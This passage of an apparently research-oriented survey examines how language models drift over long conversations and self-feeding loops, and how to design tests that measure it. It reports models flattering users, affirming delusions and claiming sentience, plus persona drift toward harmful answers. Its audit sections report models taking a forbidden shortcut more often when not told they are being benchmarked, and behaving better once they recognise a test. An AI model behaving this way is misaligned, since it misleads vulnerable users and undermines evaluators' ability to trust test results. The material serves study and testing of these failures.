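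The lack of outside input explains more of the results. Neither model brings in news, gets bored or needs anything. With open-ended prompts, most conversations between copies of Opus 4 reached the spiritual stage within 30 turns. When an auditor kept pursuing a task, only 13% reached it within 50 turns. Supplying a topic once, such as climbing, had a weaker effect, probably because the context soon contained more of the model's own text than anyone else's.

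Pairing different models may also provide some of the missing input. One reader of the survey compressed its transcripts to measure repetition, since repetitive text compresses more. The files from six pairs of different models shrank to between 26% and 32% of their original size. Files from leading models that talked to themselves typically shrank to about 10%, and one from a less well-known model, Trinity Large, shrank to under 2%. The reader called this a crude measure, and it doesn't account for file length, which also affects compression.

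More than one of these explanations may be correct. Lack of input best explains why so many different models run out of material within 30 turns, but what each model does next is best explained by its trained character. An experimenter could separate the two by inserting a new news story into the conversation every five turns. If copies of Opus 4 still reached the bliss state about as often, lack of input couldn't be the main cause.

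### Agents on shared forums

On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, many models read and answer one another's posts. The survey grouped the forum's posts by content and found a large cluster that was mostly about consciousness. Posts about consciousness were among the most upvoted.

Voting could produce this pattern without any drift in the models, although it looks like the Claude conversations on a larger scale. Suppose 10% of posts are about consciousness, and such a post is three times as likely as any other to reach the front page. These posts then make up 25% of the front page. If agents read only the front page and write about its topics in the same proportions, the share on the front page rises to 50% in the next round, then to 75% and 90%, even though no agent favours the topic when it writes. Voting could also counteract drift, because readers can vote down the word salad or empty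 messages that end many conversations between two models.

The agents' owners set them up, write their instructions and can tell them what to post. A post about machine consciousness may therefore reflect a model's habit, an owner's request, or an owner's choice of which agent to run.

To look for drift outside the live forum, the survey's author ran models in simulated threads with Moltbook's main prompts and a sample of its data. Claude began to talk about consciousness after turn 20. This doesn't rule out voting or human influence as the cause, because both had already shaped the forum the sample came from. A better test would start with an empty forum and neutral instructions, then show real votes to half of the agents and random votes to the other half. If consciousness became the dominant topic only among agents who saw real votes, selection would be the likely cause.

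## Conversations in which a person supplies the next turn

A person, unlike a second copy of the model, can change the subject or leave, but a person can also push the model in the same direction at every turn. When a long conversation goes wrong, the cause may be the person's messages, the model's own earlier replies, or just the number of turns, since a rare mistake is more likely to occur at some point in a longer conversation.

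### Drift away from the Assistant

In some conversations, a model gradually departs from the Assistant character it learned in post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this persona drift using the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the internal numbers for each role, which gave the role a position in a space with many dimensions.

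The roles differed most along one direction, which was similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

To check that this direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it. When pushed away from the Assistant, the models more often took on a new identity, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. When pushed harder, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. This resembles the bliss state, but Claude wasn't among the models tested, so the link is only a guess.

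Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The target models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, so length alone doesn't cause the drift.

The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position. But a message about code is easy to tell from one about grief, so the 53–77% figure may mainly reflect the subject of the whole conversation. The user's message is also partly a response to the model. If a model writes something mysterious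 about its inner life, a curious user will ask about it, and this analysis would attribute the drift that follows to the user.

One conversation does support their conclusion. Qwen started far from the Assistant persona because it had instructions to play a criminal, but ordinary practical questions brought it back. All its earlier replies were still in the context, so if it had mainly been imitating them, it should have stayed in the role.

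Drift isn't always harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers than one playing the angel. Across all roles, models further from the Assistant tended to answer harmful questions more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

Lu and colleagues also tried to limit the movement. Whenever a model's position on the axis fell below a threshold near the Assistant's average, their program raised it to that threshold and changed nothing else. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests that deliberately tried to elicit them by changing the model's persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They also replayed a few drifting conversations with the same user messages. Qwen's original reply to a user with worried relatives included "You're not losing touch with reality", but its reply with the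 limit was hedged and didn't encourage the user's theory. So the user's messages didn't make the bad replies inevitable. The replays don't isolate the effect of the model's earlier replies, because the limit changed both those replies and how the model processed them.

Persona drift can also happen when no person is in the conversation. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which copies of Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from their assigned personas within eight rounds of talking to each other.

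### Agreement and accuracy over several turns

A model can keep its usual character and still give in to a user. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from 2024 multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers in up to seven messages. Some messages asked whether the model was sure, and others stated a wrong answer as fact. When the messages criticised the answer, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% after the first message to 30% after the seventh, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 29% to 5%.

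Much of the decline in accuracy is consistent with a constant pressure, although Liu and colleagues say that the agreement compounds. Llama's accuracy had already fallen to 6% by the third message. When Claude's first answer was right, Claude changed its answer about 10% of the time at each message, and this rate showed little sign of increasing. At a steady 10%, an accuracy of 77% after the first message would fall to 41% after the seventh, assuming Claude never returned to a right answer. That 36-point drop is about three quarters of the actual drop, although the two figures may come from different questions. Only Claude's wrong answers became clearly less stable, and by the fourth message it was changing them 50% of the time.

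The experiment apparently had no neutral follow-up messages, so it doesn't show how often the models would have changed their answers without pressure. More turns don't always produce more agreement. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that pressure over several turns made their reasoning more sycophantic on one dataset but less so on the others.

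Performance can also fall when the user isn't pressuring the model. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% with the full instructions to 65% with the pieces. Models that made a wrong assumption early usually didn't recover. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations.

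The loss persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models on 627 instructions. When the instructions came in pieces instead of in full, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's.

### Delusional spirals

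Some people have developed delusional beliefs while using chatbots intensively. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that the chatbots cause it. Most cases begin with everyday use. The person then gradually develops unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms and amplifies. If that description is right, each party makes the other more certain, as in the theoretical conversations where the product of the two gains is above 1.

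Case reports show that such cases exist, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a detailed study of one person and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. People had delusions about radios and satellites long before chatbots, but the psychosis researcher Hamilton Morrin argues in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots differ because they respond to users and reinforce their beliefs.

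Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had harmed them, and used another model to label the 391,562 messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, but romance may not have been the cause. People who were already deeply involved may have been more likely both to write such messages and to keep talking.

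Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to estimate how much each party influenced the other. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the chance that later messages will too, and this effect fades over time. The table shows the size of the effect, the number of turns it takes to halve, and the average accumulated influence at any point in the conversations.

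| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The person's influence was strong but brief, and the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so an influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. For a typical chatbot in the logs, that would raise the chance from about 7% to about 19%.

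This is the most direct estimate of how much the model's own replies contribute, but it probably overstates their effect. A person and a chatbot influenced themselves about equally strongly and for about as long. The chatbot's average influence on itself was higher largely because it endorsed delusions nearly twice as often, in 29% of its messages compared with 15% of the person's, so the effects accumulated. A subject that lasts for many turns would also look like self-influence, even if the chatbot responded only to the person. The model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. Mehta and colleagues note that their results show an order in time, which isn't enough to establish a cause.

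Simulated users allow more control. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a model play people in growing distress, with and without a delusional belief, in 16-turn conversations. When the simulated user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models. When asked to assess the user's distress, the models recognised it about equally well in both versions. But during the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in 37% of turns without the delusion and 8% with it.

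How quickly the distress grew made no clear difference. In the delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premises for several turns were less likely to direct the user to help. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to step in later. The correlation is moderate (−0.44), but weaker models may be worse at both challenging premises and directing users to help.

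In another simulation, *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language grew much less when the chatbot's replies were adjusted to how delusional the user's language had become. The replies therefore affect a simulated user, but that user is itself a language model and may copy the chatbot more readily than a person would.

The measured drift also depends on the version of the chatbot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, which researchers normally use, as in the ChatGPT interface. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. When they retested one model through the API two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

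*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a perfectly rational user can become confident in a false belief, even if the chatbot never states anything false. To see how true facts could do this, suppose 40% of the facts about a false idea support it. At each turn, the chatbot finds two facts at random and shows the user one that supports the idea if it can. The user then sees a supporting fact 64% of the time. If the user thinks the facts are a random sample, and counts each as evidence of 60 to 40 for or against the idea, 20 facts will typically move the user from 50% to about 91% confidence.

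In Chandra and colleagues' model, warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic doesn't eliminate the problem. The user's belief escalates through selection, even if the chatbot becomes no more sycophantic over the conversation.

### Repeated attempts to get harmful content

A person who deliberately seeks harmful content can also keep trying. A safety test can count the share of single messages that get a harmful reply, or the share of whole conversations in which one appears. If a model has a chance p of giving a harmful reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one in n turns is

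1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each turn has a constant 2% chance of producing the behavior, the chance that it appears at least once is about 18% over ten turns and 64% over fifty. The rate per conversation rises steeply with length, but this isn't escalation, because the behavior is no more likely on later turns.

If the chance instead started at 2% and rose by one percentage point per turn, about 49% of ten-turn conversations would contain a harmful reply. But a constant chance of 6.5% would give the same result. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators need the rate of harmful replies at each turn, counting only conversations that haven't yet produced one.

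Even these turn-by-turn rates can mislead. Suppose half of the attempts can never succeed and the other half have a constant 4% chance per turn. The average chance falls from 2% at the first turn to 1.6% at the tenth, because some of the attempts that could succeed have already done so and are no longer counted. The average could therefore stay flat even if the chance rises within individual conversations.

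Turns in a real conversation aren't independent either. A person can learn from each refusal, so a rising rate of harmful replies may come from better attempts rather than from weaker resistance in the model. The model's earlier refusals are also part of its input, and it may imitate them, which would make a later harmful reply less likely.

### Separating the person from the model's earlier replies

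To test whether the history matters, researchers can take a late message from a long conversation and send it as the first message of a new one. If the model fails equally often both ways, long conversations have a higher failure rate only because they give the model more chances to fail. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. According to 404 Media, they tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns with a user who believed that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for using only five models and a script that adapted to the conversation.

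Conversation history also affects how models reply to messages from real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had newer models answer messages from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model saw up to 20 messages of the conversation, including the original chatbot's replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

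The tested models' replies were never added to these conversations, so the models couldn't build on their own words. They could still imitate the original chatbot's replies, which the context presented as theirs. Moore and colleagues tried to adjust for this by accounting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. After this adjustment, 100 additional messages still raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. Those messages came from both the person and the chatbot, so the increase could come from either.

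The original conversations are a poor baseline for judging whether newer models have improved. By these measures, 86% of the original replies were delusional, but when GPT-4o, which had written most of them, answered the same messages again, the rate was 50%. Moore and colleagues had chosen these passages because they were harmful, so a new attempt was likely to look better. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which the test lacked, may also have raised the original rate.

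To measure the effect of the model's own replies, researchers can keep the person's messages and replace everything the model said before its final answer. Li and colleagues did this with the instructions that came in pieces, replacing each earlier reply with "Acknowledged." and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027, which is about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions (about 0.19). The rest of the loss probably comes mostly from having to combine information spread over several messages.

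Results varied widely around the average. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling the right software functions, but fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies. To check whether the shorter context explained the gain, Li and colleagues repeated the replacement word until it was as long as the original reply. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was almost identical with short and long replacements (0.069 and 0.068).

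They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but here too each conversation had repeated chances to improve, because it had about six replies to replace. If rerunning a failed conversation unchanged improved the result 15% of the time, six attempts would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. Results do vary between runs, since only 43 of 60 selected replacements had the same kind of effect all three times.

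In everyday conversations, a model's earlier replies often seem unnecessary. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that reducing each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary often preserved the quality of later replies. About 36% of users' later messages made sense without the rest of the conversation.

A neutral conversation of equal length helps to isolate the effect of the person's pressure. If a model becomes less accurate after seven challenges but not after seven friendly questions on other subjects, length can't be the reason. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations provide this control for persona drift, and Aquilina and colleagues' conversations without delusions provide it for delusional beliefs. Liu and colleagues would need the same control to show how much of the lost accuracy is due to pressure.

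The replacement test would be most valuable for delusional conversations, where the model's influence on itself is most in dispute. Aquilina and colleagues leave replays of fixed conversations to future work. Researchers could take the histories from *DelusionEval*, keep the person's messages and replace the original chatbot's affirmations with calm replies. If newer models endorsed the delusions as often as they did with the affirmations in place, the person's messages would be enough to explain the endorsements. But a real person might have written something different after a calm reply, and a replay leaves out that part of the chatbot's influence.

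## Testing long interactions

Replacing a chatbot's earlier replies while keeping the person's messages changes only one part of a conversation. Researchers can apply the same approach to a whole experiment by running several models through one loop, then one model through several loops, to see which change affects the result. Vera Zúñiga (2026) recommends this test in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, after spending four months mistaking a property of the loop for a property of language models.

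### A sharp transition that came from the loop

Vera Zúñiga's loop was a ring of tokens. In each round, a program visited every position in random order and had the model choose a new token based on only a few neighbouring tokens. To see how a disturbance spreads, Zúñiga ran two copies of the ring that differed in one token and gave both the same random numbers. Identical rings would have stayed identical, so any later difference came from that token.

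The difference could persist at higher temperatures but disappeared at low ones. The change happened at a temperature between 0.434 and 0.439, and the numbers matched a well-known type of phase transition in physics.

This happened because the newline token filled 81 of the 96 positions at a temperature of 0.02, so a disturbance had almost nothing left to change. In Pythia-410M, a small model, a few newlines make another newline the most probable token, so a ring of newlines is a fixed point at this temperature. The model reached it from 18 of 24 random starts.

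Small changes to the loop removed most of the effect. When Vera Zúñiga put a start-of-text marker before the model's input, the most common token's share of the ring fell from 74% to 24%. The collapse also happened only when the window was one or two tokens long. Two models trained to fill gaps in a text, which is the task in this loop, didn't collapse at any temperature.

Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition comes from the probe and "says nothing about any language model". This goes a little too far, because GPT-2 Medium went through the same loop without collapsing. The transition seems to need both a very narrow window and a model that follows newlines with more newlines.

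The ring result still isn't evidence about how these models normally write. A disturbance can die out in the ring only because the program keeps replacing old tokens, and in ordinary generation a model never replaces a token. When Vera Zúñiga changed a token in ordinary text and let three Pythia models continue, the difference persisted in all 32 trials with each model.

### Measurements that follow the model

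Other measurements from the same ring did depend on the model. For example, Vera Zúñiga measured how fast a disturbance grows at several points in the training of Pythia-410M. The growth rate was −0.02 after 256 training steps, 0.07 after 512, and between 0.16 and 0.19 at every later point. Only the model changed between measurements, so the rise must come from training.

The growth rate was useless for comparing models, however. It varied by only 0.05 across ten models, while changing the window and the temperature moved it anywhere from 0.12 to 0.80. New random numbers also changed the order of the models. The most common token's share of the ring worked much better. It ranked the models similarly in reruns (0.85, where 1 means the same order every time) and across six versions of the loop (0.75).

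Changing the model and the loop separately can still mislead if a result needs a particular combination. Suppose these are the percentages of runs that end in mystical language:

| | Dialogue | Transmission chain |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 5% |
| Model B | 5% | 5% |

The mysticism needs both model A and the dialogue loop, and researchers have to test all four combinations of model and loop to see this. If they compared the models only in dialogue, they would conclude that the model causes it, and if they tested only model A in both loops, they would conclude that the loop does.

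### Measuring the stochastic floor

Each combination of test conditions also needs repeated runs to measure how much results differ by chance alone. Kaplanski's loops ran for 30 steps, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. In the loop with the 12,000-character memory, the model kept continuing a text. At step 15, a program inserted up to 400 tokens from another run of the same loop, so the insertion resembled something the model might have written. Software then sorted the most recent 4,000 characters at each step into one of 12 clusters of similar text.

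Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, which is the floor. After a 400-token insertion, a disturbed run and its undisturbed twin ended in different clusters 67% of the time, 32 percentage points above the floor. After a 20-token insertion, which is two sentences or less, they did so 41.5% of the time, only 7 points above the floor.

Kaplanski's results involve three kinds of change:

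- Immediate change: the run moves to another cluster as soon as the text goes in.
- Net change: the rate at which disturbed runs end apart from their twins, minus the stochastic floor.
- Lasting change: the run moves immediately and is still outside its old cluster at the end. A stricter version requires it to be in the same new cluster.

Of 200 runs with a 400-token insertion, 69 changed cluster immediately. At the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 were in a third one, and 13 had returned to the original. So 28% of all the runs changed permanently if ending in any cluster other than the original counts, or 16% if only staying in the new cluster counts. Kaplanski elsewhere gives about 36% for the looser definition, which doesn't fit these counts, since only 34.5% of the runs moved at all.

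A net change of 32 points doesn't mean that the insertion redirected 32% of the runs. Suppose redirected runs always end apart from their twins, and the others do so at the usual rate. If q is the redirected share, then

q + 0.347(1 − q) = 0.67,

which gives a q of about 0.49. On that assumption the insertion redirected about half of the runs, well above the 28% with lasting change. Some insertions may therefore have taken effect gradually, without an immediate jump.

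Changes lasted less often in this loop than with the full history because the inserted text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. With the full history, lasting change in the looser sense reached 50% at about 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. In the stricter sense, it was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. Most of this dip disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, so stopping at step 30 partly caused it.

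At these large doses, the immediate change is nearly automatic, because a 1,500-token insertion has about 6,000 characters and filled the entire 4,000-character window that the software was sorting. A similar problem affects loops that keep only the last output. In the default version of that experiment, the inserted text replaced the output, and nearly every run changed cluster. When the model was given the insertion but the loop kept the model's own output, only 12–32% of runs changed cluster.

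Kaplanski counts 600 pairs of undisturbed runs for the 34.7% floor, but 50 starting texts with four runs each give only 300 distinct pairs, so Kaplanski probably counted each pair twice. With 300 pairs, the 95% interval would be about 29–40% instead of 31–39%. In a pilot, runs with off-topic insertions ended apart only 22–26% of the time, which is below the later floor, so a floor from one experiment can't be reused in another.

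The choice of clusters affects the result even more. At 400 tokens, the rate of lasting change in the stricter sense was 10% with four clusters, 16% with 12, and 40% with a method that set the number of clusters automatically. Texts in the same cluster have similar content, but they may differ in whether they are true. All the loops used small models from one company, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

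### A worked test plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot becomes more flattering about a user's business idea over 50 turns. It writes 300 opening messages about different ideas, some dry and some already excited, and runs three conversations from each. In two, a simulated user asks neutral questions, and in the third the user gets more and more excited. The difference between the two neutral conversations measures the stochastic floor, which is how much conversations vary by chance. Comparing the third conversation with the neutral ones shows what the user's excitement adds.

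The company then repeats all three conversations with a chatbot that is given only the last ten turns. If flattery rises with the full history but not with the short one, the older text probably contributes to the rise. This makes six conversations per opening, or 1,800 in total. Running a second model would double the total and complete the grid.

Testing many different starting texts is more useful than repeating a few. Kaplanski estimated that inserting about 40 tokens makes half of the runs end differently from their twins. But the starting texts came from only five families, and the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 242 tokens. More runs from the same families wouldn't have narrowed the interval much.

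The same conversations can provide results for 1, 10, 25 and 50 turns, as long as the simulated user isn't given the planned length. A user model given a length of 50 turns might not send its strongest message until turn 45, and the chatbot's response would then look like late drift. Continuing a few dozen conversations to 200 turns would also be worthwhile, since some image loops were stable for hundreds of steps and then changed.

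A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 10 for flattery. It gets the replies in random order, each with the message it answers but no turn number. To check the judge for drift, the company has it score the same replies again with the whole earlier conversation attached. If the scores go up, a judge that reads whole conversations would give rising scores even when the replies stay the same. People should also score a sample of early and late replies, in case the judge overrates a style that is more common in later replies.

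Before running these tests, the company should try its analysis on data with a known answer, such as one set of transcripts in which writers have steadily raised the flattery and another with the replies shuffled. Vera Zúñiga withdrew four conclusions after checks against systems with known answers. A separate bug produced a correlation of 0.83 between the growth rate and a measurement that was exactly zero all 24 times, because the program had ranked the tied zeros by their order in the list.

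The company should report the average score and its spread at every turn. Suppose at turn 50 the scores from the same opening typically differ by 1.5 points between runs, and the excited user's conversations average 0.5 points higher. In a single conversation, a half-point difference could easily be chance, but over 300 openings the random error of the average is only about 1.5/√300, or 0.09 points, so the rise would be clear.

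Cost limits the length of such tests because the model has to reread the whole conversation at each turn. Suppose each user message has 100 tokens and each reply has 300. Over 50 turns, the model reads 495,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, one turn costs 1.3 cents, ten turns cost 27 cents, and 50 turns cost $4.56, or $2.06 if the model is given only the previous ten turns with each new message. The 1,800 conversations would cost about $6,000, not counting the simulated user, the judge or any discount for rereading the same text.

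### How many conversations a rare outcome needs

The plan uses 300 openings so that each condition has a good chance of revealing a rare outcome. If something happens in 1% of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. To get this down to 5%, n has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If an outcome happens in 1% of conversations, testers need to run 299 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They need 2,995 if it happens in 0.1% of conversations.

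This works only if the conversations are independent. Five runs from each of 60 openings also make 300 conversations, but if the opening alone determines whether the outcome occurs, they give only 60 separate chances to see it, and the probability of seeing it falls to 45%.

Seeing an outcome once also isn't enough to compare how often two models produce it. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, researchers need about 2,300 conversations with each model. That many 50-turn conversations are hard to afford, but the same number of single exchanges costs about $30 per model.

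### What developers do now

Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn safety tests separately in its 2026 system cards. The multi-turn tests can show when in a conversation a model reacts, as well as whether it does. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models did. In July, Anthropic added a set of multi-turn tests on elections for Claude Opus 5.

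Developers use automated audits to test for broader problems, such as deception or flattery. In the open-source tool Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. In one scenario from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tries to get the model to support irrational plans.

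Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a full run as covering more than 170 scenarios, with up to 30 turns each and a judge that can score 38 qualities. A run typically takes a few hours. Anthropic's own audits are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports that *Claude Mythos Preview* went through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. That many sessions is plenty for detecting a behaviour that could appear in any scenario. But if only 20 scenarios could bring it out, there would be about 40 relevant sessions, and a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them would have a 33% chance of appearing at least once.

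Petri is good at finding bad behaviour, but its default settings aren't suited to measuring drift. When the model refuses, the auditor can repeatedly go back to an earlier point and try something else, and the successful path may be much shorter than 30 turns. The judge also scores the transcript as a whole, so its score alone doesn't show whether a problem grew or appeared suddenly.

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* describes helpful options in Petri that let users turn off the ability to go back, compare limits of 15 and 30 turns, and run each scenario several times. By default, Petri averages the repeated scores, which can hide a rare failure. If four runs score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 2.8. Taking the highest score would reveal the failure, but that score tends to rise with more runs, so both models being compared need the same number of runs.

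Meridian Labs suggests dropping or rerunning audits that score high for getting stuck in loops, because high scores often reflect a failed audit rather than the target's behaviour. That makes sense when the auditor caused the loop, but if the target caused it, dropping the conversation removes the behaviour that a study of attractors is meant to find.

### Models that recognise the test

Simulated users are cheap and easy to control, but a model may detect that it isn't talking to a real person. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewriting the scenarios to address this, and having a second model reject implausible messages before they reach the model being tested. Together, these methods produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. The message filter is off by default in the current version of Petri.

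The rewritten scenarios often placed an opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation, among more ordinary material. In these scenarios, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity. A longer, more realistic test can therefore make a model look safer even if its inclinations haven't changed.

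When a model recognises a test, the change in its behaviour can also look like drift. If a simulated user has a 3% chance at each turn of revealing that it is simulated, it will have done so in 14% of conversations by turn 5 and in 60% by turn 30. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would then seem to improve as the conversation goes on. Testers can check for this by seeing whether the improvement begins at the turn where the model first shows signs of suspecting a test.

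The problem is growing with newer models. Anthropic's analysis of internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

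Two other experiments suggest how much test awareness affects behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. A small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a much larger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing made little difference (57% and 53%).

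A test of long conversations could use the same method. Half of the conversations would begin with a line telling the model that it is being tested, and comparing the two halves at each turn would show whether the gap in the model's behavior changes. If the gap closes because the model starts to behave the same way in the conversations without that line, it has probably worked out that it is being tested.

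### When a short test is better

Long tests are necessary when a behaviour depends on the history of the interaction. Perez and colleagues found two models whose toxicity ranking reversed between the first step and the ninth, which no number of single replies would have revealed. But if each reply has the same chance of going wrong, short tests find the problem far more cheaply. At the prices above, one 50-turn conversation costs as much as about 356 single exchanges. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, the long conversation has a 5% chance of showing a failure, while the single exchanges together have a 30% chance.

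Short tests can also catch problems that longer ones miss. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, so those tests alone wouldn't have shown the decline. The cause of a problem is also easier to find in a single exchange, because the model has no earlier replies to imitate.

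Testers can get some of the benefits of both by saving a long conversation and regenerating its last reply many times. With the token counts and prices above, 20 new versions of the fiftieth reply cost about $3.40, compared with $91 for 20 complete conversations. Testers can use the new replies to estimate how often the model fails after that history, but they still need some complete runs to estimate how often conversations reach such a history.
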